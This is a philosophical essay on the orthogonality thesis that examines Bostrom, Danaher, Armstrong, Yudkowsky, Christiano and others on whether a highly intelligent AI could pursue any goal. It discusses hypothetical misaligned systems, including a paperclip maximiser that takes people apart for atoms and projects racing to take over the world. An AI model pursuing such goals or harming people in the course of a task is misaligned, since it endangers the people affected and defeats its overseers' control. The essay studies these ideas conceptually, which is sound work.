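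## Bostrom's 2012 argument: intelligence without full rationality

Bostrom set out the orthogonality thesis so that it could be true even if a Kantian were right that good planners, as rational agents, must eventually question their ends. He made it a thesis about intelligence instead of rationality, and he added fallback positions in case beliefs can motivate an agent without a desire.

### What Bostrom means by intelligence

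Bostrom's positive argument, which takes one sentence, is that an agent can search intelligently for good plans in the service of any goal. He pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and motivation on the other, where each point represents a logically possible artificial agent. He allows some exceptions. A very unintelligent system might not have enough memory for complex motivations. A system might also need some processing power before it "has" motivations, since they must be connected to the way it makes decisions. A mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

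Bostrom called these constraints "weak" in 2012 but dropped the word from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, as *How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014) points out. That post argues that the constraints exclude indefinitely large regions of the graph and so, strictly speaking, make the thesis false. Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, a longer defence of the thesis, agrees that it is false if taken literally. But Bostrom only claims that intelligence can be combined with "more or less" any goal, and the exceptions don't support the hope that intelligence brings benevolence, because wanting paperclips takes very little memory and gives a machine no motive to become stupid.

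Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction and planning. He avoids "rationality" because some philosophers use it in a "normatively thicker" sense, in which calling an agent rational partly means approving of its ends. The philosopher John Danaher illustrates the difference in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014) with someone whose great desire is to count all the blades of grass in the world. A philosopher might call this person irrational, while an economist would ask only whether the person's preferences are consistent and guide their actions. Bostrom's notion is closer to the economist's, but it also requires great skill at getting what one wants.

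A machine can be intelligent in this sense whether or not it has a normative reason to do anything. Bostrom chose the concept because he wants to work out what different systems would do, and a system could be very powerful even if it failed every substantial normative standard. He treats Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays the same way. He allows that Parfit may be right that the man is irrational, and asks us to grant only that the man isn't necessarily unintelligent.

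In an earlier post, *Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality* (2012), Danaher called this a "dubious definitional game". He suspects that if Parfit's example works, it is because anyone very skilled at prediction and planning would be unable to stay indifferent to their future Tuesdays. This would be a serious objection, because it concerns what skilled planners can be like, not what to call them. But Danaher doesn't identify any planning skill that would remove the indifference, and a man who misses Parfit's point about days of the week can still be excellent at scheduling operations. Danaher also says he has no idea whether someone could build a superintelligent agent with this indifference.

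### The motivating belief objection

Danaher's main contribution was to state clearly the argument Bostrom needs to answer, which Danaher calls the motivating belief objection. His 2012 version is roughly as follows.

1. The more intelligent an agent is, the more accurate its beliefs are, including its moral beliefs.
2. An agent with accurate moral beliefs will be motivated to act on them.
3. So the more intelligent an agent is, the more likely it is to act on accurate moral beliefs.
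4. Accurate moral beliefs forbid an agent from having certain goals.
5. So the more intelligent an agent is, the more likely it is that something prevents it from having those goals.

Premises 1 and 2 are the two steps of the bridge premise, recognition and motivation. The argument also moves from "forbid" in premise 4 to "prevents" in the conclusion. Forbidding a goal means saying there is a normative reason against having it, while preventing a goal means stopping an agent from having it. Premise 2 is supposed to connect the two, but an agent could be somewhat motivated to give up a goal it believes is wrong and still keep it.

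The Humean theory of motivation contradicts premise 2, but Bostrom doesn't rely on that theory. He describes three ways the orthogonality thesis could be true even if some beliefs motivate on their own.

#### Overriding desires

However intelligent an agent is, it might have standing desires strong enough to outweigh any motivation its beliefs produce. This reply concerns only motives, so it is consistent with the agent having true moral beliefs and decisive normative reasons to act on them.

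Danaher doubts that such desires are possible. He thinks that if moral beliefs motivate at all, they must motivate very strongly, because a moral belief gives someone a "decisive reason" to act or not act. But a reason is decisive in the normative sense when it outweighs the opposing reasons, and it can do that without strongly moving anybody. Someone can be convinced that she has decisive reason to see a dentist and still put it off for another month. In the 2014 post Danaher attributes the view to a "staunch moral realist", who will say that moral beliefs are likely to overwhelm other motives. But moral realism alone doesn't imply this, so the realist would need a further premise about the psychology of every possible agent.

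A commenter in *Superintelligence 9*, an online discussion for readers of Bostrom's book, makes the opposite complaint. The commenter accepts the Humean theory and thinks Bostrom is drawing a trivial distinction by distancing himself from it. The commenter argues that we can measure a motivation's strength only by comparing it with other motivations, so saying that desires could overwhelm motivating beliefs essentially means that such beliefs motivate only weakly. In that case, the Humean theory is false but close enough to the truth that the difference doesn't matter.

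The two positions are close, but Bostrom needs less than the commenter suggests. The Humean theory is about all agents, whereas Bostrom needs only some possible agent whose desires are stronger than its motivating beliefs. The belief that killing is wrong might move nearly every human very strongly, and a machine could still want paperclips more. Bostrom must rule out only a belief that would override any desire in any mind that held it, as knowledge of the Form of the Good was supposed to do on Mackie's reading of Plato.

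The orthogonality thesis requires that a very intelligent agent could have a drug addict's craving, not that agents keep their goals as they become more intelligent. If a medical treatment made an addict vastly more intelligent, her craving might not be as strong as before. This is compatible with the thesis, because a very intelligent agent could still have the craving if, for example, she acquired it after the treatment.

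#### Intelligence without the motivating beliefs

Bostrom's second suggestion is that an agent could be arbitrarily intelligent without ever acquiring the beliefs that would motivate it, which contradicts premise 1. If the missing beliefs are about what the agent ought to do, then it lacks knowledge of normative reasons. Those reasons might still apply to it, just as the petrol in the glass was a reason for the man not to drink, even though he didn't know it was there.

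Danaher dismissed this argument in 2012, when he thought that having accurate beliefs was part of being intelligent. By 2014 he had become more sympathetic. Intelligence in Bostrom's sense is about getting what one wants, and an agent may not need true beliefs about everything to do that. Danaher compares this to Alvin Plantinga's argument that evolution selects for survival, which doesn't guarantee minds that form true beliefs. The comparison is imperfect because the people who build AI systems would presumably try to give them true beliefs. But Danaher recognizes that Bostrom only needs high intelligence to be possible without true beliefs "in the domains we might like", and he says this claim is harder to defeat.

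This seems to me the wrong place to rest the objection in any case, because "accurate beliefs" covers very different subjects. 

A paperclip maximiser needs accurate beliefs about iron ore and about how people will react when it threatens their cities. It is less clear that any of its plans would fail if it had no opinion about whether those people deserve to live.

#### Minds without beliefs or desires

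Bostrom's last suggestion is a system so alien that nothing in it works like a belief or a desire. The motivating belief objection would not apply to it. But Bostrom adds that this would help only if someone could construct such a system to pursue any given final goal, and Danaher rightly replies that this merely restates the orthogonality thesis. The suggestion shows that an argument about beliefs doesn't cover every conceivable machine, but it gives no independent reason to think that the alien machines could pursue any given goal.

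It is also hard to describe such a system in terms of reasons. If it has no beliefs, it does not act in light of any consideration, so it has no motivating reasons in the strict sense. It may not be subject to normative reasons either, any more than a flood is. We could still say that it has goals in Armstrong's informal sense, in which an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. If the system ends up making ice cream whatever the circumstances, making ice cream is one of its goals.

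### Granting the moral facts

Bostrom then considers a case much less favourable to his thesis, in which there are objective moral facts that any fully rational agent would understand, and anyone who fully understood them would be motivated to act accordingly. He replies that an agent might still have impeccable instrumental rationality while lacking some other faculty needed either for full rationality or for full understanding of the moral facts.

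Here Bostrom grants, for the sake of argument, that some normative reasons don't depend on the agent's goals. He also grants the bridge premise for fully rational agents, and denies only that it must hold for intelligent ones. Bostrom's agent could be good at forecasting while missing what the moral facts require, just as a tone-deaf acoustician might be able to predict exactly which chords will make an audience wince.

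The reply works only if the missing faculty is separate from skill at planning, which Bostrom says is possible but doesn't argue is true. Kantians can dispute it. They think that some ends are more rational than others and that a fully rational agent would be moral. If intelligence also brings rationality, then making machines more intelligent should make them morally better. But someone could accept Kant's view of rationality and still deny that skill at planning brings that kind of rationality. The Oxford University Press post takes this view, suggesting that even if Kant is right about agents with conscious goals, plans and values, a "myopic machine" could fall outside his argument and still be extremely efficient at manipulating its surroundings to satisfy its desires.

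### Armstrong's argument from construction

Armstrong, who was Bostrom's colleague at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, sets moral realism aside because he thinks philosophers can't currently settle that dispute empirically, whereas the question of which motivations people could put into a machine is mainly empirical. Nobody expects a cruise missile's trigger to block detonation because people will die, and he asks whether an "ultra-smart bomb" would be any different.

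Armstrong would prefer to speak of efficiency, since "intelligence" has too many connotations. It sounds plausible that all rational beings designed by humans would follow the same morality, but ridiculous that all "superefficient algorithms" designed by humans would accomplish the same task. This is a good warning that word choice can affect how plausible a claim sounds, but it doesn't settle the matter, because a Kantian might think that any sufficiently general and efficient algorithm would be a rational being.

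Armstrong's version of the thesis is that highly intelligent agents can exist with almost any final goal, as long as the goal isn't too complex and doesn't refer to the agent's own intelligence. A goal that took five planets' worth of material to write down would be too complex. He begins with AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent that maximises any reward signal it is given. No other agent does better than AIXI by more than a fixed amount, but no computer could run it. Armstrong then imagines giving such an agent a goal *G* and asking it to design a machine that could exist in our universe and would pursue *G*. If the agent would succeed, then such a machine is possible, even though the agent that designs it is not.

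Anyone who denies the thesis must say that for some *G* the designer would fail, and that a highly motivated human society would fail too, even with a million years and enormous resources. Armstrong finds this extraordinarily hard to believe. Someone who thinks that intelligence guarantees morality will already believe that these attempts would fail for every immoral *G*, so the argument mostly shows how much that person is committed to.

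Armstrong's argument about oracles is harder for the opponent to answer. An oracle is a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world, including what would happen if someone took a certain action. Armstrong proposes connecting an oracle to an AI of merely human ability that has goal *G*. The weaker AI asks the oracle what each available action would lead to, then picks the one that best achieves *G*. The combined system is superintelligent and pursues *G*.

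This design fits Bostrom's suggestion that an intelligent agent might never acquire the motivating beliefs, because the part of the system that chooses receives only forecasts from a separate oracle, which makes no choices. An opponent could reply that the oracle would discover the moral truth for itself and refuse to help. That reply implies that no one could build a superhuman predictor that simply answers people's questions. The existence of moral truths doesn't support such a strong claim about motivation without the bridge premise. Armstrong admits that his arguments don't prove the thesis for machines that humans could build, but he thinks they make it more likely.

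Armstrong also mentions an argument, which András Kornai takes from Alan Gewirth's *Reason and Morality* (1978), that all agents must respect one another's rights to freedom and well-being. "Must" is ambiguous in the same way as "reason". It might mean that an agent who violates these rights is being inconsistent, or that no agent will violate them. Gewirth argues for the first claim. Even if he is right, agents are sometimes inconsistent, so we would need another premise to predict what an agent will do.

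### Should "intelligence" include having good ends?

Some critics think Bostrom's definition leaves out something essential. In *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, Wright and Sparks (2023) argue that a machine which doesn't do what there is good normative reason to do isn't really intelligent, however sophisticated it is. They are responding directly to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who wants machines to learn what humans want instead of pursuing fixed objectives. Wright and Sparks consider this an improvement, but they object that humans sometimes want things that aren't worth wanting. They want machines to assess for themselves which ends are good.

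A companion paper by Sparks and Wright (2023) in *Human-Centered AI* draws on Aristotle to explain what this kind of rationality involves. They imagine Ebenezer, who works tirelessly for money and neglects his relationships and everything else he might care about. His preferences are consistent, so he is rational on the economist's model, and an AI assistant should help him get rich. On the Aristotelian model, nobody can deliberate well in pursuit of a bad end, and Ebenezer's end is bad. Sparks and Wright compare this with a geometer who has no good way to construct a figure because it has no geometrical construction.

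If we use "intelligent" in this demanding way, the paperclip maximiser isn't intelligent and the orthogonality thesis is false, but the machine will make just as many paperclips. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) anticipated this problem and replaced "machine superintelligence" with "machine superoptimizer", noting that people tend to associate intelligence with good qualities and not with dishonesty or unreliability. A superoptimizer is just very capable of achieving its goals in a wide variety of environments. This capability gives us no grounds to predict that it will be honest, that it will decide it has made enough paperclips, or that moral arguments will persuade it. If we restate Bostrom's thesis in terms of this capability, the demanding definition of "intelligent" doesn't affect it.

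The reply defeats the objection if the objection is only about the meaning of a word. It wouldn't defeat a critic who claimed that machines can't acquire the capability without becoming sensitive to good reasons. Sparks and Wright hint at such a claim when they discuss character. A callous person may not notice that someone recently bereaved is grieving. Even if he does notice, he will probably comfort them clumsily, because he feels no sympathy. If this were true of every mind, a machine without compassion would be worse at understanding and influencing people, and Bostrom would have to count that as a lack of intelligence.

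Some people are counterexamples, however. Swindlers who target widows can be very good at recognising grief, and some can convincingly pretend to share it. People seem able to notice suffering without sympathy, though sympathy may be the usual way. Wright and Sparks also recommend that researchers change what they build, which would be unnecessary if every highly capable machine automatically responded to normative reasons. Their proposal makes the most sense if the orthogonality thesis is true in Bostrom's sense of "intelligence".

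### Do rational agents need final goals?

*After Orthogonality*, a 2026 essay in the online AI magazine The Gradient, questions the other half of the thesis by arguing that rational people don't have final goals and that rational AIs shouldn't have them either. According to the essay, human actions are rational because they belong to practices, such as mathematics or friendship. A mathematician tries to do excellent mathematics, which builds on earlier excellent work and tends to lead to more of it. It would be artificial to ask whether she values her proof for itself or for the mathematics it will make possible.

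The essay's formula for this is "promote x x-ingly". Someone devoted to kindness wants there to be more kindness in the future, but tries to bring it about by being kind. The essay gives a rough mathematical version of this attitude, which we can write as follows:

U(*a*) = *f*(kindness of *a*) + *g*(expected total kindness of the agent's later actions, given *a*)

Here U(*a*) is the value the agent assigns to an action *a*. Both *f* and *g* have upper and lower limits, and the limits on *g* are tighter. The agent will accept a slightly less kind action now if it greatly increases future kindness. But it will refuse to do something very cruel to increase future kindness, because *g* can never grow large enough to make up for the loss in *f*. An agent that maximised total kindness would do the cruel thing if it led to enough kindness later.

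This is an attractive description of how people pursue many of the things they care about, but it does little to undermine the orthogonality thesis. The essay grants that the kind of optimiser it criticises "may well be a natural type of agent". A footnote allows that its preferred agents can be described as maximising a utility function, though an unnatural-looking one. If a final goal is whatever an agent pursues for its own sake, acting kindly can be a final goal.

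We could also restate the thesis for agents that follow practices and ask which practices a highly capable agent could be devoted to. In the essay's account, excellence in a practice must tend to produce more excellence of the same kind. Warfare might meet this condition, since a brilliant campaign can provide territory, recruits and experience for the next one. The essay expresses the hope that virtues such as kindness and honesty will govern how agents carry out all their practices. But an agent could be devoted to one practice without having those virtues, so this hope would need a separate argument.

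The essay's one argument about what would happen to optimisers is that their own subroutines may begin by serving the goal and gradually take over. Its example is a government that sets up a secret police force to protect democracy and gives it more money whenever it reports finding an anti-democratic agitator. The police may grow until they distort the government's efforts to promote democracy. An agent that promotes democracy only by democratic means should be more stable, according to the essay. If this is right, we might expect fewer long-lived optimisers, but it wouldn't follow that a superintelligent paperclip maximiser is impossible.

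### From "possible" to "likely"

People often infer likelihood from possibility when they discuss the orthogonality thesis. Even if a superintelligence could have almost any goal, its intelligence could still be evidence of which goal it will have. And even if its intelligence were no evidence, it would not follow that its goal will almost certainly be bad for us, however small the fraction of possible goals that are compatible with human survival. A piano tuner could tune a piano to almost any set of pitches, but most pianos sound alike because people want them to sound that way.

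The word "orthogonal" probably contributes to the confusion, because statisticians sometimes use it to mean "uncorrelated". Armstrong's statement that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on an agent's final goals is also ambiguous. It could mean that few combinations of intelligence and goals are impossible, or that learning how intelligent an agent is barely changes what we should expect it to want. His arguments support the first reading.

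Most AI developers would not want to build a machine that would kill them, so if giving a machine acceptable goals is not much harder than giving it other goals, most superintelligences might be friendly even though the orthogonality thesis is true. Bostrom, however, says that it would be easier to create an AI with a simple goal, such as making paperclips, than one with human-like values. If he is right, that is a reason to worry, but his claim is about engineering and doesn't follow from the thesis.

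Evidence about people also bears on how likely intelligence is to come with good character. Armstrong points out that great scientists have ranged from the humanitarian Darwin to the vindictive Newton, which shows that a person can be intelligent without having good character, but not how often this happens. The AI researcher J. Storrs Hall cited a negative correlation between IQ and criminality as partial evidence that machines might be more moral than we are. Muehlhauser and Helm reply that the correlation may depend on human brains and societies, which have little to do with machine intelligence.

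*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* develops the philosopher Nick Land's idea that selection favours agents that value self-preservation, resources and greater capability for their own sake. If this is true, intelligence and goals would be correlated among the agents that arise and survive. Bostrom's thesis would still be true, because an agent can be possible even if it is unlikely to last. The correlation also wouldn't show that the surviving agents had better normative reasons for what they do, since selection can make a goal common even if it isn't worth pursuing.

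Danaher suggests that we should proceed for now "as if" the thesis is true, because moral realism and motivational internalism are both uncertain and the potential risks are so great. This is sensible as a precaution, but to estimate how likely a dangerous goal is, we would need to know how developers choose goals for their machines, how reliably training instils those goals, and which systems survive. This evidence is all about motivation, so it could show that paperclip maximisers are extremely unlikely without establishing whether one would have any normative reason to stop.

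## Yudkowsky's paperclip maximiser that asks only factual questions

Bostrom protects the orthogonality thesis by using a narrow sense of "intelligence". Yudkowsky goes further in his article on the thesis for the explanatory website Arbital. He describes how a paperclip maximiser, which he calls Clippy, could work without any view about what is good, reasonable or justified.

Yudkowsky treats the thesis as a claim in computer science about which designs for minds are possible. It requires only that, for each goal, at least one possible design could pursue it, even if other designs could not. For example, AIXI-tl, a version of AIXI with limits on computing time, can only have goals about its own sensory data, such as a reward signal, so it would be hard to give it the goal of creating diamonds in the world around it. The thesis matters to Yudkowsky because it implies that people could build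 a nice AI, and that if they tried and failed, the AI would not decide to be nice anyway.

### Aliens who pay for paperclips

Suppose aliens credibly offer humanity a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip it makes. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make lots of paperclips. They would estimate how many each plan would produce and look for one that would produce many. They would also grow food, since they would need to eat to keep making paperclips.

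Yudkowsky uses the example to distinguish two forms of the thesis. According to the weak form, making paperclips is a tractable goal, so some possible agent pursues it. The strong form adds that this agent needn't be twisted, inefficient or unable to reflect on itself. It can be at least as good at making paperclips as we, or superintelligent versions of us, would be if aliens paid us to make them. Neither form covers goals that no agent could achieve, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd.

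The aliens' money gives people a normative reason to make paperclips, since they could spend it on hospitals. Without the money, that reason disappears, but the facts about steel and wire stay the same. So the difficulty of finding a good plan doesn't depend on whether the planner has a good reason to carry it out.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's article objects that the example of the aliens is about how hard goals are to accomplish, when the dispute is about how hard they are to hold. The people in the example never come to want paperclips for their own sake. A machine that did might need a mental block to stop it noticing that paperclips are pointless, and the block might make it less intelligent. Yudkowsky accepts that the strong form of the thesis would then be false. He also doesn't make the thesis true by definition. If minds turned out to have special trouble continuing to pursue anything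 except kindness to all sapient life, he would count that against it. The example therefore gives us a standard for judging a paperclip maximiser, but it doesn't show that any machine could meet it.

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) defines the strong and weak theses differently. Its strong thesis is that nearly any intelligence level and goal are compatible in every environment, and its weak thesis is that they are compatible in at least one environment. A counterexample to this strong thesis need not be a counterexample to Yudkowsky's.

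### From facts to action

David Hume complained that writers on morality move from statements about what *is* to statements about what *ought* to be without explaining the step. Many philosophers conclude that no "ought" follows from an "is" alone. Yudkowsky needs only the much weaker claim that we can investigate many facts without considering what ought to be done about them. For example, we can find out whether it is sunny without deciding whether to go outside, even though the weather may affect which choice is better.

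His argument goes roughly as follows.

1. Some propositions state simple facts, which say nothing about what is better or what anyone ought to do.
2. A mind can discover simple facts by making observations and reasoning from other simple facts.
3. "How many paperclips would this policy produce?" and "Which policy would produce a lot of paperclips?" are questions about simple facts.
4. So a mind can answer these questions without considering what is better or what it ought to do.
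5. An engineer could build a machine that carries out whatever policy the second answer names.
6. So there could be a machine that is very good at making paperclips and never ranks anything as better or more justified than anything else.

Motivation comes in at the fifth step. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) quotes a 2013 version in which Yudkowsky says one constructs the agent by "hooking up that answer to motor output".

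Even someone who thinks an "ought" can follow from an "is" could accept this argument. Suppose goodness were a complicated natural property, so that a good enough scientist could calculate what ought to be done. Clippy could do the calculation too, but the result would affect its actions only if it affected the number of paperclips.

The questions in the third step are purely factual once the machine has some criterion for what counts as a paperclip, even a silly one, because how many objects meet that criterion is a matter of fact. Choosing the criterion may well require judgement about what paperclips are for, such as when deciding whether to count a staple, or a perfectly shaped paperclip that is too small to hold any paper. A commenter on the article wonders whether Clippy might stretch the meaning of "paperclip" once it learned that static electricity can hold sheets of paper together.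 A bad criterion is a problem for whoever wanted useful paperclips, but it doesn't stop the machine from acting.

The second and fourth steps are more vulnerable, because an investigator has to choose which experiments to run and which questions to think about. Yudkowsky acknowledges that this seems to require some ranking. The natural reply is that "Which experiment would lead to the most paperclips?" is another factual question. Clippy can't answer it for every choice, since that also takes time, so at some point it must follow a procedure. But it can do so without thinking that it ought to, just as a proof-checking program rejects invalid steps without the mathematician's belief that she should check them. Whether Clippy's own methods are reliable is also a factual question.

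### Rival values or no values

Yudkowsky describes two ways to think about the resulting machine. In the shallow version, Clippy ranks outcomes by how many paperclips they contain, and this ranking plays the same role in its reasoning as our ranking of outcomes as better or worse plays in ours.

On the deeper version, nothing in Clippy corresponds to our ranking of outcomes as better or worse. It orders policies by how many paperclips they would produce, but this is only an ordering by quantity, just as a weighbridge can sort lorries by weight without judging the heavier ones to be better.

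The difference matters because the paperclip maximiser can seem to support the view that all goals are equally justified. Someone might reason that the maximiser is extremely intelligent and has no mental defects, so it would surely have noticed if human values were more justified than its own. Since it hasn't noticed this, perhaps they aren't more justified.

The shallow version makes this reasoning tempting because it treats Clippy as a competent judge who has reached a different verdict. A defender can reply that "justified" is one of our concepts, and that Clippy has its own standard of justification, which favours paperclips. But then we can ask which standard is more justified, and the dispute starts again. After each such reply, Clippy still looks like one side of a disagreement that no amount of intelligence can settle, and it is natural to suspect that there is no right answer.

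On the deeper version, Clippy has reached no verdict on the value of human life, because it never considered the question. When it takes someone apart for their atoms, we learn only that doing so leads to more paperclips. Similarly, a chess program that beats a crying six-year-old is not disagreeing with parents who think that children should sometimes win. If Clippy rewrites its own code, it again picks the version that it expects to lead to the most paperclips, without asking whether that version is justified.

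This means we can't infer from Clippy's behaviour that all goals are equally justified, but it doesn't show that they aren't. It also doesn't support the goals-suffice claim or the only-goals claim. The shallow version can make the goals-suffice claim sound natural, because if Clippy has values of its own, it is easy to go on to say that those values give it reasons. The deeper version doesn't have this effect, because it describes only forecasts and a mechanism that acts on them.

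### Could there be minds that think 2 + 2 = 5?

Yudkowsky's arguments are meant to show that a highly intelligent mind could want paperclips above all. He tests whether they prove too much by asking if they would also show that a highly intelligent mind could think 2 + 2 = 5.

One argument Yudkowsky tests is based on the number of possible minds. If it takes a million bits to describe a mind, there are 2^1,000,000 possible descriptions, so the statement "some mind wants paperclips" has many chances to be true. But so does "some mind thinks 2 + 2 = 5", and we would expect such a mind to be weak or defective. Yudkowsky concedes that, to a sceptic, the argument supports at most an "ultraweak" version of the thesis. A commenter compares it to arguing that some integer must have two different prime factorisations because there are so many integers.

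A crude version of the argument from Hume is no stronger. Something inside a mind causes it to judge that curing cancer is better than making paperclips, and a mind with different internal causes would judge differently, but the same is true of judgements about arithmetic.

Yudkowsky thinks a fuller version of Hume's point works better. He argues that there is no tiny "better than" relation among the quarks, so we can change how a machine ranks actions without changing its predictions about quarks. As it stands, this argument is incomplete, because there is no tiny number two among the quarks either. The important difference between arithmetic and ranking is that mistakes in arithmetic spoil predictions. A machine that buys two tonnes of steel and then two more, and thinks it has five, will run out of steel sooner than it predicts.

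The fuller version therefore needs another argument, which does survive the test. If Clippy knows as well as we do which policies lead to more paperclips, it is at no disadvantage in science or engineering. It can study electromagnetism without being curious about it if it sees that doing so will help it make paperclips. A mind that gets its sums wrong, however, would be at a disadvantage. A moral realist can accept this difference and still insist that truths about reasons are as objective as those of arithmetic. To resist the argument, she would need to find a forecast or plan that would go wrong because Clippy had missed a truth about what is worth doing.

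The arguments from the aliens and from existing mathematical designs also have no obvious counterparts for false arithmetic. Researchers have written formulas for agents in which one can fill in any goal, but nobody has a straightforward design for an otherwise effective agent in which one can fill in any answer to 2 + 2. Yudkowsky's argument that agents guard their goals still holds in its more detailed form too.

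These formulas refute the claim that every possible mind must end up with the same goal, but they require absurd amounts of computing power. The most advanced designs as of early 2017 could reason about themselves, but their computing time grew roughly doubly exponentially with the size of the propositions they considered. A critic could still say that practical versions are possible only for benevolent goals. Yudkowsky knows of no reason to believe this, and points out that the critic would have to keep revising the claim as researchers found more efficient designs.

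### Christiano's objection to 99 per cent

Yudkowsky was 99 per cent confident in the thesis. In the comments on his article, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano objects that this is far too high. He says the thesis isn't very interesting if it means only that a crude search could pursue any goal given unlimited computing power. If it means that agents with any goal could be arbitrarily efficient, he thinks 99 per cent "seems clearly crazy".

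Yudkowsky replies that he would count the thesis as true if a paperclip maximiser could be, say, 95 per cent as cognitively efficient as any other agent with the same resources, and about as technologically sophisticated. Christiano had in mind a gap that shrinks to nothing as systems become more sophisticated. He still considers a 99 per cent probability too high if the required efficiency is only 50 per cent, though he would then call the thesis "very likely". He thinks the only robust argument for the thesis is that agents with unlimited computing power could probably have any goal, which has no bearing on efficiency.

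Christiano gives several examples of how the thesis might fail. Processes inside a powerful agent might evolve to spread themselves. An agent with a particular goal would have to work to restrain them, while one that only wanted to expand its influence could let them compete. Some useful algorithms might naturally optimise sensory signals, and redirecting them to goals in the outside world might use up a constant fraction of the agent's resources. Complicated goals might also take more resources to pursue than simple ones, which he thinks is much more likely to be a problem for human values than for paperclips.

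A small loss of efficiency might not matter much. Christiano imagines two projects racing to take over the world. Their productivity varies randomly, typically by a factor of two, so a project with a 5 per cent handicap would still win about 48 per cent of the time.

Christiano's examples all concern the resources needed to build and run a machine with a particular goal. None involves a machine realising that paperclips aren't worth making. If he is right, the strong form of the thesis could be false whether or not the bridge premise is true, and its falsity would give us no more reason to expect intelligent machines to be kind. Christiano says that most plausible failures of orthogonality would be bad news.

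### Does Clippy act for reasons?

The deeper version prevents us from treating Clippy as a judge of values, but it also makes Clippy less like an agent. On this version, Clippy doesn't take anything to favour buying a steelworks, even though it seems natural to say that its motivating reason is that the steelworks will yield more paperclips. Perhaps its forecast of more paperclips merely causes the purchase, as a drop in temperature causes a thermostat to switch on the heating.

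Whether this is right depends on what acting for a reason involves. *Elusive Reasons and the Motivational Constraint* sets out one analysis, on which an agent acts for a reason only if it believes something, regards it as a reason for the action, and is moved by these attitudes in the right way. On that analysis, Clippy has no motivating reasons. Silverstein, in *Agency and Normative Self-Governance*, looks for ways to avoid the related conclusion that anyone who reasons about what to do must see some justification for doing it. According to Butterfill, in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, some purposive actions happen because the agent is aware of reasons for them, and others involve no such awareness. If so, Clippy can buy the steelworks on purpose without regarding anything as a reason to buy it.

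Philosophers who write about AI also disagree about this. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that a system that learns from rewards and searches ahead using a model of its environment can do something we may reasonably call acting for reasons. Clippy also searches ahead using such a model, so it seems to qualify if searching ahead is what matters. Eva Schmidt, Kevin Baum and Timo Speith take a similar view of some AI systems in a talk listed in Utrecht University's *Opportunities and Limits of Artificial Moral Agents* (2026). They argue that explaining a system's output by its practical reasons can describe what drives the output, rather than just offer a convenient story.

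Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, argues against explaining the outputs of machine-learning models by appeal to reasons. If motivating reasons are causes or dispositions, it is unclear how the states of an opaque model could be the normative attitudes that acting for a reason involves. To explain an action by showing what made it look good to the agent, we need to know what the agent cared about and believed, and Graff thinks that such models have no recognisable concerns or beliefs.

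Clippy isn't opaque in this way. We know by stipulation what it is trying to produce and how it chooses its actions, so we can explain accurately and in detail why it bought the steelworks. But on the deeper version, the explanation can't show what made the purchase look good to Clippy, because nothing looks good to Clippy. The shallow version comes closer to meeting Graff's requirement, but it creates a difficulty for a defender. The more Clippy's ordering resembles a set of values, the easier it is to say that Clippy acts for reasons, but the more Clippy looks like a judge who disagrees with us.

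The weak form of the thesis can be true on either answer if being an "agent" requires little enough. On the definitions in *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026), a system has beliefs if it represents how the world is, and desires if it represents a state to be brought about or ranks several such states. Clippy has both, even if it ranks states only by their number of paperclips. *Against Coercion* distinguishes having aims and trying to achieve them, as many animals do, from planning explicitly in terms of reasons, and suggests that current language models arguably already do some planning of this kind. If that is right, the deeper version may not describe those models well. This wouldn't refute Yudkowsky, who needs only one such design to be possible, but we couldn't assume that a machine built from a language model would be as indifferent to reasons as Clippy is.

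### Do any reasons apply to Clippy?

The man who mistook petrol for gin had a normative reason to put the glass down. He didn't know it, but he could have found out and put the glass down for that reason. It is less obvious that something can have normative reasons if it can't respond to anything as a reason.

The usual view is that only agents have normative reasons. Vaesen (2006), in *How Technology Ought To Be Interpreted*, attributes to Joseph Raz a version on which human beings can have reasons to do things but objects can't. The view also fits theories that explain reasons in terms of reasoning, such as Paakkunainen's (2017) account in *Can There Be Government House Reasons for Action?*, which takes normative reasons to be premises in good practical reasoning. If Clippy only makes forecasts and acts on them, it may not engage in practical reasoning in the relevant sense, and it is then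 hard to see how anything could be a reason for it.

Williams holds that a normative reason must be one the agent could act for. If Clippy can't act for any reason, this view also implies that there is no normative reason for Clippy to stop. Sinclair (2016), in *On the Connection between Normative Reasons and the Possibility of Acting for those Reasons*, defends Williams's claim against an apparent counterexample. If the claim is true, anyone who says there is a reason for Clippy to stop must also show that Clippy could stop for that reason.

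Watkins (2025), in *Reasons for Non-Agents*, rejects the usual view altogether. He argues that there are reasons for smoke detectors to sound when exposed to smoke, and for Venus flytraps to close around their prey when stimulated. This is a serious problem for theories like Paakkunainen's, since neither smoke detectors nor flytraps reason about what to do. If there can be reasons for a smoke detector, there can surely be reasons for Clippy, whether or not it is an agent.

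It doesn't follow from Watkins's conclusion that there is a reason for Clippy to spare anyone. We might think there is a reason for the smoke detector to sound because that is its function, or because people will die if it doesn't. If reasons for non-agents come from their functions, there is also a reason for a landmine to explode when somebody steps on it, and perhaps one for Clippy to make paperclips. If they come from what would happen to people, there is a strong reason for both to do nothing. The first explanation suits the flytrap better, since nobody is in danger if it stays open. So someone who wants to use Watkins's conclusion to criticise Clippy would still need to argue that reasons to protect people apply to machines made for something else.

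Graff's doctoral thesis at Utrecht University, *Decision-makers without Reasons* (2026), reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that AI systems that exist now or may exist in the foreseeable future have no moral reasons. Graff finds that none of the main theories of reasons convincingly settles whether AI systems can have moral reasons, and proposes an alternative based on Ludwig Wittgenstein's philosophy. According to Utrecht University's *PhD defence Joris Graff*, the idea is that people can make moral choices because they belong to a community whose members learn from one another and hold one another responsible, a "form of life" that Graff argues these AI systems don't share.

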